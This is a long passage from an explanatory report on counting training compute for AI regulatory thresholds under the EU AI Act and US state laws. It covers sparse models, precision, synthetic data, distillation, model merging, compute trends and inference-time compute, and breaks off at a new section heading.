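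The difference can be very large. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists a model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens:

| Parameters counted | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| active | 6 × 13 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| all | 6 × 400 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |

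The correct total is about an eighth of the European threshold. Counting all the parameters would put it at four times the threshold, slightly above Llama. The Commission's version of the short formula uses the total number of parameters, but its guidelines offer the formula only for dense models. For other designs, the Commission says to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass, which gives the right answer for a sparse model too.

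Active parameters almost certainly give the correct count of operations, but it is less clear whether that count is a good guide to capability. Developers choose sparse designs because they get more capability from each operation. The law treats a sparse model and a dense model with the same training compute alike, though the sparse one will often be more capable.

Some models are sparse on a finer scale. When two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero, Nvidia's chips can speed up the calculation by skipping the multiplications by zero. A chip without this feature would need about twice as many operations for the same model, so a literal count would depend on the chip as well as the model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the operations with non-zero parameters. This avoids the problem, much as leaving out recomputation stops the total from depending on the amount of memory.

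### Shorter numbers and the chip export rules

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Developers once trained mainly with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit ones, and some now use 8-bit numbers for much of the computation. Shorter numbers are less exact, but chips can process them faster.

Suppose a developer trains the same model on the same data with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The short formula gives the same total, because the number of parameters and tokens has not changed. At the same utilisation, an H100 can finish in half the time or perform twice as many operations in the same time.

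The Commission, the Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit or 32-bit one, because the number of operations affects capability much more than their precision does. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

American export controls on chips take precision into account. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency responsible for them, revised its rules for advanced chips in October 2023. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment* explains that the revision replaced an earlier measure, bits multiplied by trillions of operations per second, with "total processing performance". The formula is

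total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers usually do, so the first two terms together give the speed on the chip's data sheet. For two Nvidia chips:

| Chip and format | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 16 | 4,992 |
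| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

One of the levels in the rule is 4,800, which the A100 just exceeds. The H100 gets almost the same score in both formats, as it should, because it is the same chip. If the score left out the bit length, the chip's apparent performance would double whenever someone quoted its 8-bit speed. Older American export rules for computers dealt with this problem by counting only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits, a measure under which nearly all AI training would count as zero.

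If the AI Act also weighted operations by bit length, it would cover different models. A threshold of 10²⁵ operations at 16 bits would become 1.6 × 10²⁶. A developer could then perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations with 8-bit numbers, or 4 × 10²⁵ with 4-bit numbers, before reaching it. Yet according to Erben and colleagues, the resulting models would be nearly as capable as 16-bit models trained with the same number of operations. Weighting by bit length makes sense for comparing chips, but counting all operations equally suits a threshold meant to indicate capability.

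That argument depends on evidence about particular number formats. It is strongest for 16-bit numbers, which developers have used for years. If training with very short numbers turned out to need many more operations to reach the same ability, counting every operation equally would overstate those models' ability.

### A coefficient of 0.16

An extreme case of low precision leads Erben and colleagues to a surprising suggestion. Some experimental models store each parameter as either +1 or −1, which takes only 1 bit. To multiply a number by such a parameter, a computer only has to keep or reverse its sign. A footnote in their study proposes that the coefficient for these models could fall from 6 to 0.16, based on figures for a model with 30 billion parameters:

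- ordinary 16-bit model: 5.21 for multiplication + 2.45 for addition = 7.66
- 1-bit model: 0.06 for multiplication + 0.14 for addition = 0.20
- 7.66 ÷ 0.20 = 38.3, and 6 ÷ 38.3 ≈ 0.16

The figures come from *BitNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced this type of language model. They are estimates of the energy, in joules, needed to process a text of 512 tokens. The footnote mistakenly gives them as picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. This doesn't affect the ratio, but the ratio compares amounts of energy and is a poor measure of the number of operations.

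Wang and colleagues' equations make it possible to count the operations instead. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying tables of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters and an input of 4,096 by 512 numbers:

| Model | Multiplications | Additions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 8.59 billion | 8.59 billion | 17.2 billion |
| 1-bit | 0.02 billion | 8.59 billion | 8.6 billion |

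The 1-bit model needs almost no multiplications but just as many additions, so the total number of operations falls by half. Energy use falls much further, because multiplication takes about two thirds of the ordinary model's energy and nearly all of that is saved. The remaining additions also use less energy. Wang and colleagues use estimates of 0.007 picojoules for adding two 8-bit integers and 0.16 picojoules for adding two 16-bit floating-point numbers, though each counts as one operation.

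The energy figures also cover only the forward pass, in which the model processes text. The footnote gives its result as an estimate for inference, but the 6 it reduces is the coefficient for training. In training, Wang and colleagues keep a high-precision copy of every parameter, because small adjustments would otherwise be lost when the software rounded the parameters to +1 or −1. They also keep the results of the backward pass in high precision. *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model of the same family that has 16-bit weights for training and a compact version for inference only.

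The three steps at the start give a better estimate of the training coefficient, between 4 and 6 depending on the chips, rather than 0.16. If the chips do the work as ordinary floating-point multiplication, the coefficient stays at 6. If they skip the multiplications in the forward pass, that pass takes 1 operation instead of 2, and the total falls to 5. Passing the error back also uses the 1-bit parameters, so chips designed for the purpose might save another multiplication there, which would bring the total to 4.

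The wording of the law also affects which operations count. Wang and colleagues argue that counting floating-point operations does not suit 1-bit models, because most of their computation uses integers. If the forward pass used only integer additions, only the backward pass would count under a literal reading of the AI Act. The California and New York laws would count both passes.

A regulator that accepted 0.16 would be measuring energy but calling the result operations. A developer could then stay within the European threshold while training a 1-bit model whose parameters and data give 3.75 × 10²⁶ operations by the short formula, 37.5 times the usual limit. Using 0.16 also conflicts with Erben and colleagues' own advice, in the same study, to count the operations actually performed and to count them equally at every precision.

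The coefficient would also change with the chips and the model. The 0.16 assumes a 7-nanometre manufacturing process. For the same model, Wang and colleagues' figures for an older 45-nanometre process give a coefficient of 0.19. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters on the newer chips, it would be 0.21.

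## Which computation belongs to a model

A finished AI model rarely comes from one training run. Its developer may have trained it on text that another model wrote, scored its answers with a third model, merged several versions and abandoned others. The formulas for counting operations work for each of these steps separately, but they don't determine which steps to add together. Miller could see that the fragment of wood on his copy K was not part of the pound, but nothing visible separates the computation that belongs to a model from the rest, so a rule has to specify which steps count.

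The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, the total across all the stages and source models that the law attributes to one model. Article 51(2) uses the word "cumulative" without defining it. Under Recital 111, the total includes computation for any activity meant to make the model more capable before its release. The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. This description does not cover computation by users after release.

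### Two tests for what to count

Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), propose two questions:

1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the state of that model at the time?

The computation counts if the answer to either question is yes, and otherwise doesn't. In their view, computation is more like collecting a dataset if its product could be used just as well to train other models.

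The general rule in the European Commission's guidelines is wider and counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Compute used to privately generate a set of worked mathematics problems would count, because the problems make the model better at mathematics. It would fail both of the study's questions, because any other model could learn from the same problems.

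The Commission uses the wide rule only for the 10²⁵ threshold. For its 10²³ indicator of a general-purpose model, it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. If a developer used 9 × 10²² operations for updates and 3 × 10²² to generate private data, the model would be below the indicator, although its total under the wide rule would be 1.2 × 10²³.

The table compares how the two documents and the Frontier Model Forum's principles treat the difficult cases under the 10²⁵ threshold. "Probably" marks entries that follow from the guidelines' general rule because no specific rule covers them.

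| Computation | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| generating synthetic data | leave out | no rule | count, including rejected samples, unless the data is public |
| training a larger model used for distillation | leave out | no rule | leave out |
| running that larger model | count | no rule | probably count |
| training a reward model | leave out, unless the two models train each other | no specific rule | leave out |
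| running reward and reference models | count if the results are useful only to this model | no rule | probably count |
| abandoned runs | leave out | leave out | leave out if they only taught people something |
| merging versions of a model | count each stretch of training once | count everything if the developer then trains the result as a whole | count the training of the combined parameters |
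| building several finished models into one | count only the largest | as for merging | count the training of them all |
| generating games or answers for self-play | count | no rule | probably count |

### Text written by another model

Training on synthetic data involves three computations: training the model that generates the data, running that model, and training the new model on its output. Everyone counts the third, which is ordinary training. The European Commission disagrees with Erben and colleagues about the second.

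Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations by the short formula. Suppose that one trillion of those tokens are synthetic, that another 100-billion-parameter model wrote them, and that the developer kept only a tenth of what it wrote. Generating text takes one forward pass per token, or 2 operations per parameter:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴

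The possible totals are:

- without generation: 9 × 10²⁴
- with generation of the text that the developer kept: 9.2 × 10²⁴
- with generation of all the text: 1.1 × 10²⁵

The study's rule gives the first total, which is below the European threshold, while the Commission's rule for private data gives the last, which is above it. In a similar example in the guidelines, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them all to find the best 10.

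Erben and colleagues leave out the computation used to generate synthetic data for several reasons. A dataset keeps its value after training ends, and other developers can reuse it, as they can reuse text written by people. An auditor may be unable to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, or which model wrote it. The computation behind each text also varies, since one developer might keep the best of 10 attempts and another the best of 100. A dataset can also come from many models. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, drew on 17, many from companies that don't disclose their computing.

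These are good reasons to leave out data that a developer downloads. They are much weaker when the developer ran the generating model itself, because it can record every forward pass, including those for rejected text. The Commission makes roughly this distinction by excluding publicly accessible synthetic data, which may be indistinguishable from other public text. The hardest case in between is private data from another company's closed model. The developer knows how many tokens it bought but may not know how many parameters the model has, so even a 30% margin of error could be hard to meet.

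The study acknowledges that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, which weakens its proposal. A court would probably use the recital to interpret "cumulative", so a provider in the EU would be unwise to follow the study on this point. California's and New York's lists of training stages don't mention generating data, so the same model could have a lower total in those states.

The Commission's rule can also, oddly, produce different totals for equally capable models. If two developers trained identical models on identical text, but one had generated the text privately and the other had found it on a public website, the first developer's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the second's would be 9 × 10²⁴.

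### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The teacher may supply finished text, or it may supply the probability it assigns to each possible next token, which gives the student more information. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to supply probabilities for a trillion tokens, and trains a student with 8 billion parameters on them:

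- training the student: 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 4.8 × 10²²
- running the teacher: 2 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10¹² = 8.1 × 10²³
- training the teacher, which Meta did earlier: 3.8 × 10²⁵

Running the teacher takes 17 times as many operations as training the student. Together they take 8.6 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the European threshold. Counting the teacher's training as well would bring the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the threshold, for a student with 2% of the teacher's parameters.

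Erben and colleagues would count the first two. The European Commission expressly excludes the third, and its rule on private training data should include the second. Excluding the teacher's training avoids adding Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to the count for every student trained from Llama. But the student benefits from that training, so it is probably more capable than a model trained with the same 8.6 × 10²³ operations on ordinary text alone.

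The study's treatment of distillation fits poorly with its treatment of synthetic data. It lists the teacher's probabilities among inputs that depend on the model in training. But if the text is fixed in advance, a developer can store the probabilities and reuse them to train other students, as it can with synthetic text. If the teacher had written the trillion tokens instead of assigning probabilities to them, the study would leave out the 8.1 × 10²³ operations, though the teacher would have done about as much arithmetic.

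*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an article on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the guidelines to mean that a distilled version carries the original model's compute, so it is still a general-purpose model if the original was one. The Commission's annex seems to contradict this, because it excludes the training of "parent" models used in distillation. But the article's interpretation has some support elsewhere in the guidelines, which treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle and mention distillation in that context. If the distilled version is legally the same model as the original, it may share the original's classification without a separate count. The guidelines don't reconcile the two passages.

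### Reward and reference models

After pre-training, developers often train a model to give answers that people prefer. This usually requires auxiliary models, which help with the training but are not part of the finished product. A reward model, for example, scores answers. The JRC study works through a method called direct preference optimisation, using Tülu 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 405B that the research institute AllenAI trained further and documented in detail:

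1. Several outside models, and the model that AllenAI started from, answer a set of prompts.
2. Another capable model rates the answers, and the developer pairs useful answers with less useful ones.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, calculates how probable it finds each answer in a pair.
4. The model in training does the same. The software compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the parameters to favour the better answers.

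Erben and colleagues leave out the first two steps, because other developers could reuse the answers and ratings. They count the third because the reference model's probabilities are useful only for training this particular model, and the fourth because it updates the parameters. The reference model needs 2 operations per parameter per token and the training needs 6. With 150 million tokens, that makes

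(2 + 6) × 405 × 10⁹ × 150 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁰

The original model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so preference training added about 1 part in 80,000. That training raised the average score on a set of tests from 58.2 to 61.2. No plausible rule for counting the reference model's computation could change whether Tülu exceeds a threshold.

The disagreement may be larger when two models train each other. In a generative adversarial network, one model creates images while a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both. Both would apparently also count under the Forum's principle that jointly trained networks form one model. The European Commission excludes compute for training auxiliary models and makes no exception for this case, so on a literal reading the second model's training might not count.

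Erben and colleagues would count training computation whatever its purpose. They advise against exempting safety training because developers often can't separate it from training that makes a model more capable. The Commission does exclude purely diagnostic work, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Self-play and reinforcement learning

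DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For every move, it searched through many possible continuations, then adjusted its parameters to predict the moves the search had favoured. According to Erben and colleagues, generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations and training on it took 10¹¹. Counting only the training would miss 99.8% of the total.

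They count the search because its results depended on how well the program played at that moment. A different program would have gained much less from the same positions. The search also counts under the Commission's general rule because it created private training data that made the program stronger.

The same question arises when developers use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or a reward model scores them, and the training software makes the successful ones more likely. Suppose the model writes 16 answers of equal length. Each token costs 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on:

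- If the developer trains on all 16 answers, generation is 2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25% of the total.
- If it trains only on the best one, generation is (16 × 2) ÷ (16 × 2 + 6) = 84%.

California and New York list reinforcement learning among the stages that count, but their definitions don't specify whether to include the computation used to generate answers during that stage. By the second calculation, including or excluding it could change the stage's count by a factor of six.

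How much this matters depends on the share of a model's compute that goes to later training. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took 3.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1% of its pre-training compute. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, they cite an estimate that later training took about 20% of the total. They add that they probably would not have expected such a large share a year earlier. Other developers of reasoning models had not published comparable details, and the share at leading companies may have changed a lot since then.

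For a model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training, the effect of different shares would be:

| Later training as a share of the total | Cumulative training compute |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 20% | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |

A definition that counted only pre-training would therefore have included nearly all of Llama's compute, but would already have missed a fifth of R1's.

### Abandoned runs and merged models

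Developers run many experiments that never become products. The Frontier Model Forum leaves these out of a model's compute count because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues compare them to published research, which also helps later models without being part of any one of them. The European Commission excludes compute that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used in a project that leads to a more efficient training technique.

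Part of a single run can also be abandoned. Suppose training goes wrong after 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the developer resumes from a copy saved at 5 × 10²⁴. The last 10²⁴ operations contribute nothing to the final parameters, so they should not count. A developer that estimates compute from total chip-hours has to subtract them, because that total includes the time the chips spent on them.

The guidelines don't cover rejected versions of a whole model, so it is less clear what the Commission would do if a developer trained ten versions to completion and released the best. Erben and colleagues and the Forum would leave out the computation used for the other nine. But choosing the best version is closer to choosing the best 10 of 100 samples, where the Commission counts the computation used for the rejected 90, than to a lesson learnt by humans.

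Merging raises the opposite problem, because several sets of parameters end up in one model. In the simplest form, the developer averages copies saved at different points in the same run. This adds almost no computation, and nobody should count the run more than once. A developer can also train several specialised versions from one base model and then average those. If the base took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and each of three versions took another 10²⁴, there are three possible totals:

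- the largest version alone: 8 + 1 = 9, or 9 × 10²⁴
- the base once, plus each version's own training: 8 + 3 = 11, or 1.1 × 10²⁵
- three complete models: 3 × 9 = 27, or 2.7 × 10²⁵

Erben and colleagues recommend the second total because only it matches the work done by the chips, which trained the base once. The Commission requires providers to include the compute that trained the combined parameters, which most naturally means the same total. Erben and colleagues warn that merging usually improves a model less than the added compute would suggest, so even this total may exaggerate the merged model's ability.

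The study recommends a very different count when a developer combines existing models as the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. If ten models each took 10²⁵ operations, Erben and colleagues would count 10²⁵ for the result, the largest amount used for any one of them. They argue that the combination mostly uses abilities the ten models already had. The Commission's rule on integrating existing parameters would give 10²⁶. The Forum's rule would also give 10²⁶, before counting the extra training, if the developer then trained the ten together.

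The Commission's answer is easier to defend as a measure of computation, because training the ten models produced the parameters in the final model and so meets the study's own first criterion. Erben and colleagues chose the maximum because it is practical, and they accept that regulators may need to reconsider it.

### Ignoring components below 20%

Recording every small contribution would be a burden, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers should not have to track components in detail if together they make up less than 20% of total training compute. The regulator could still ask developers to count any of them if it had particular concerns about risk.

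The figure comes from the disagreement between the two methods of estimating compute, which differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. In this part of the study, Erben and colleagues combine the estimates with a geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the lower estimate is *a* and the higher is 1.4*a*, the result is

√(*a* × 1.4*a*) ≈ 1.18*a*

This is about 18% above the lower estimate, and they rounded it up to 20%. They reasoned that a component smaller than the uncertainty in the total is not worth tracking.

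That works for Tülu's preference training, which was about 0.001% of the total, but it works less well near the threshold. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training and 2 × 10²⁴ of other work. Leaving out the other work, which is 18% of the total, would reduce the count from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold. Measurement errors can raise or lower the count, but leaving out a component always lowers it. A developer may also know the component's size quite accurately, even if the total is uncertain.

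A small amount of computation can greatly improve a model's ability. The study cites research in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. The compute used to teach DeepSeek-R1 to reason was right at the proposed cut-off. The regulator's power to ask about smaller components is therefore important, but it is useful only if the regulator knows what to ask about.

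The European Commission did not adopt the 20% cut-off. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5%, the same allowance as the Forum's. The final guidelines replaced this allowance with the 30% margin. The Commission says it allows the margin because precise estimates can be difficult, which does not justify leaving out a component of known size.

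### When a modified model has a new provider

Often a company takes another developer's finished model, trains it further and sells the result. The European Commission does not want every such company to take on a provider's duties, so it treats a company as a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

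For Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

1. A third of 3.8 × 10²⁵ is about 1.27 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. Training all the parameters takes 6 × 405 × 10⁹ = 2.43 × 10¹² operations per token.
3. A modifier would reach the limit after about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion that Meta used.

Tülu's preference training used 5 × 10²⁰ operations and would have to be about 25,000 times larger to reach the limit. The limit is relative to the original model's training computation because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. A company that trained an 8-billion-parameter model further could also use up to a third of the original number of tokens, but this would take far fewer operations than on a larger model.

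If the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10²² otherwise. For Llama, this would reduce the limit from 5.2 trillion tokens to about 1.4 trillion. The AI Office's draft had set fixed limits on the modification's own compute, even if the modifier knew the original total. For originals without systemic risk, it also had a second test that used that total.

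A company that exceeds the limit becomes the provider of the modified model. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the company can normally limit its documentation to the changes and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

The Commission expects few modifications to be this large, and it offers no experimental evidence for choosing one-third. DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the figure may be too high. If later training took 20% of R1's total computation, it used a quarter as much as the training of DeepSeek's earlier model. A separate company that did this later training would have stayed below the one-third limit, even though the training made the model much better at reasoning. The Commission could still find such a change significant, because the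 one-third figure is only an indicator.

Which company does the training can also matter more than how much it does. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and later receives another 2 × 10²⁴. If the original provider does the extra training, the result counts as the same model under the guidelines, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the Commission. If another company does it, the addition is only 22% of the original, so that company would not normally become a provider.

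The second test in the AI Office's draft dealt with this case by adding the two amounts. If the sum exceeded 10²⁵ and the modifier could reasonably be expected to know the original total, the draft presumed that the modifier was the provider of a model with systemic risk. The final guidelines omit this test and leave it unclear which company, if either, must assess the risks of the modified model.

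## Why a fixed threshold catches different models over time

Even if everyone agreed on what to count, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover different models from one year to the next because AI development changes. Over time, developers use more compute for their largest models, get more capability from each operation, and use more compute to run models after training. The operation itself stays the same size, unlike a pound defined by a platinum cylinder, which can lose mass.

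The relation between training compute and capability changes every year, which makes a fixed limit more of a problem for AI models than for lorries. A given axle weight wears the road about as much now as it did in 2001, so the 44-tonne limit still has much the same effect.

### Larger training runs

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold equal to the compute of the largest existing training run, and the largest runs then grow by a factor *g* each year. The threshold will be only a tenth of the largest run after

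12 ÷ log₁₀ *g* months

With fourfold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1/log₁₀ 4 ≈ 1.66 years, or about 20 months. The latest estimate is higher. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026 by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, puts growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, which shortens the time to 17 months.

Training compute has grown because developers use more chips, better chips and longer runs, but runs may soon stop getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown by 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else made up the difference, growth in compute would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 times (5 ÷ 1.4). At that rate, a threshold set at the size of the largest run would be a tenth of the largest run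 22 months later.

Estimates for individual models are less regular than the trend. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European threshold was therefore a fifth of the largest run when negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. A 2026 overview by Epoch AI still lists its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, or fifty times the threshold.

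If the largest runs had grown fivefold a year from Grok-3 onwards, one of them would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ by July 2026. Either growth has slowed since early 2025, or developers disclose too little for outsiders to estimate their largest runs.

Growth did pause at OpenAI, where GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models were each about 100 times larger than the one before, and *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations of pre-training to continue the pattern. Epoch AI explained in a September 2025 newsletter that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stages after pre-training, and applied it to a smaller model. Epoch expected the next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, once OpenAI had learned how to scale up post-training.

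### The same capability from less compute

Better training methods and better data let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same formula gives 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3 ≈ 25 months until a capability needs only a tenth of the compute. Developers could then match a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations by using 2 × 10²⁴, which is well below the European threshold.

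The threefold figure is close to an older estimate. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to yearly factors of 6.3 to 1.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6 times a year.

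Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 tests into a single capability scale and then separated the effect of compute from that of efficiency:

1. They compared models of different sizes from the same family, which Meta had trained with the same methods and data. On average, multiplying the compute by *e* (about 2.72) raised capability by 0.168 units.
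2. They subtracted the effect of compute from the progress of the leading models. The remaining improvement was 0.297 units a year.
3. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed *e* to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6 times as much.

The result depends heavily on the first step. Two of the three model families give annual gains of 4 and 5 times, while the third gives 20 times. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the third but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their full range is 1 to 50 times.

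Anson Ho has since offered a personal best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, in Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest figure here comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has yet used to reach each level of capability.

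| Estimate | Annual gain | Range | Months until a capability needs a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 | 28 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 1–50 | 15 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | 10 times | 2–50 | 12 |
| MIRI | 60 times | – | 7 |

These rates are too uncertain to write into a law. Ho says the best guess might change from day to day, and lists several problems with the data: developers often keep their training compute secret, tests become too easy within a year or two, and some developers train specifically to do well on them. Ho's 2024 study also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

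The efficiency gain also seems to depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸. If the gain does vary with the size of the run, a regulator could not correct thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁶ by the same factor.

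Rising efficiency could eventually make dangerous training runs too small for regulators to detect. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it, and that compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough. A single H100, a data-centre chip, performs about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year at 40% utilisation, an 800th of the European threshold. If a capability takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a year on that chip would be enough in about six years with threefold annual efficiency gains, or about three years with tenfold gains. This rough estimate assumes that the gains are as large for small runs as for large ones, which the Transformer experiments give reason to doubt.

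### One threshold with two purposes

Growth in training runs can justify raising a threshold and rising efficiency can justify lowering it, depending on what the threshold is for. The table starts with 10²⁵ in December 2023 and shows what the threshold would be three years later under each purpose.

| Purpose | Annual change | Threshold in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| keep pace with the largest runs | × 5 | 1.25 × 10²⁷ |
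| cover the same capability, if efficiency triples yearly | ÷ 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| cover the same capability, if efficiency grows tenfold yearly | ÷ 10 | 10²² |

The first two results differ by a factor of more than 3,000. The first figure is much lower if it is based on the largest known run instead of the trend. The compute used in the largest known run has grown tenfold since 2023, so a threshold set at a fifth of it would now be 10²⁶.

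Erben and colleagues recommended raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ so that it would cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because officials can properly examine only a limited number. They also argued that a dangerous model may become less so as society learns to cope with its capabilities, for example by using AI for defence.

They were reluctant to lower the number because doing so would cover old models as well as new ones. Suppose an efficient 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations and is dangerous. A threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ would cover it, but also a much weaker model trained with the same compute in 2022. The law would then need a further condition, such as the date of training.

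The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which supports raising the threshold. A state legislature worried about, for example, help with making a biological weapon has more reason to care about a fixed level of capability, because that danger remains when another company trains a larger model.

Erben and colleagues also assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, though they said the measurements were very uncertain. They warned that the threshold might have to be lowered if efficiency began growing faster than compute. This may already have happened, since compute is growing 5 times a year and Ho's best guess for efficiency is 10, but the efficiency estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 2 to 50.

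### Compute spent after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more work on each question. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before answering. Software can also run a model on the same problem many times and choose the best attempt, or let the model use tools and check its own work.

For a model with 100 billion parameters, each token of an answer takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations:

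- a short answer of 500 tokens: 10¹⁴ operations
- a long chain of reasoning of 50,000 tokens: 10¹⁶
- 100 attempts of that length: 10¹⁸

The most thorough approach uses 10,000 times as much compute as the short answer. Answering ten million questions that way would take 10²⁵ operations, but none of those operations would count towards the model's training compute, so its legal class would stay the same.

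*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers directly might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or makes repeated attempts. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show how much compute could shift to where the law doesn't count it. The paper cites four ways for a developer to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones. Only one, spending more compute when the model is used, requires no additional training.

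Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Some of this progress comes from reinforcement learning, which counts as training, and some from longer answers, which do not, but the index cannot separate the two. Capacity to run models after training is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6 times.

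Changing the number does little to solve this problem. If a legislature lowered its threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ to cover models that reason for longer, it would also cover many that do not. Erben and colleagues reply that these techniques fall outside a rule aimed at developers because people apply them after release. That is fair when a customer builds the software that makes 100 attempts, but less convincing for a product such as OpenAI's o1, which its developer trained to reason at length and sells that way.

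### How many models exceed the thresholds

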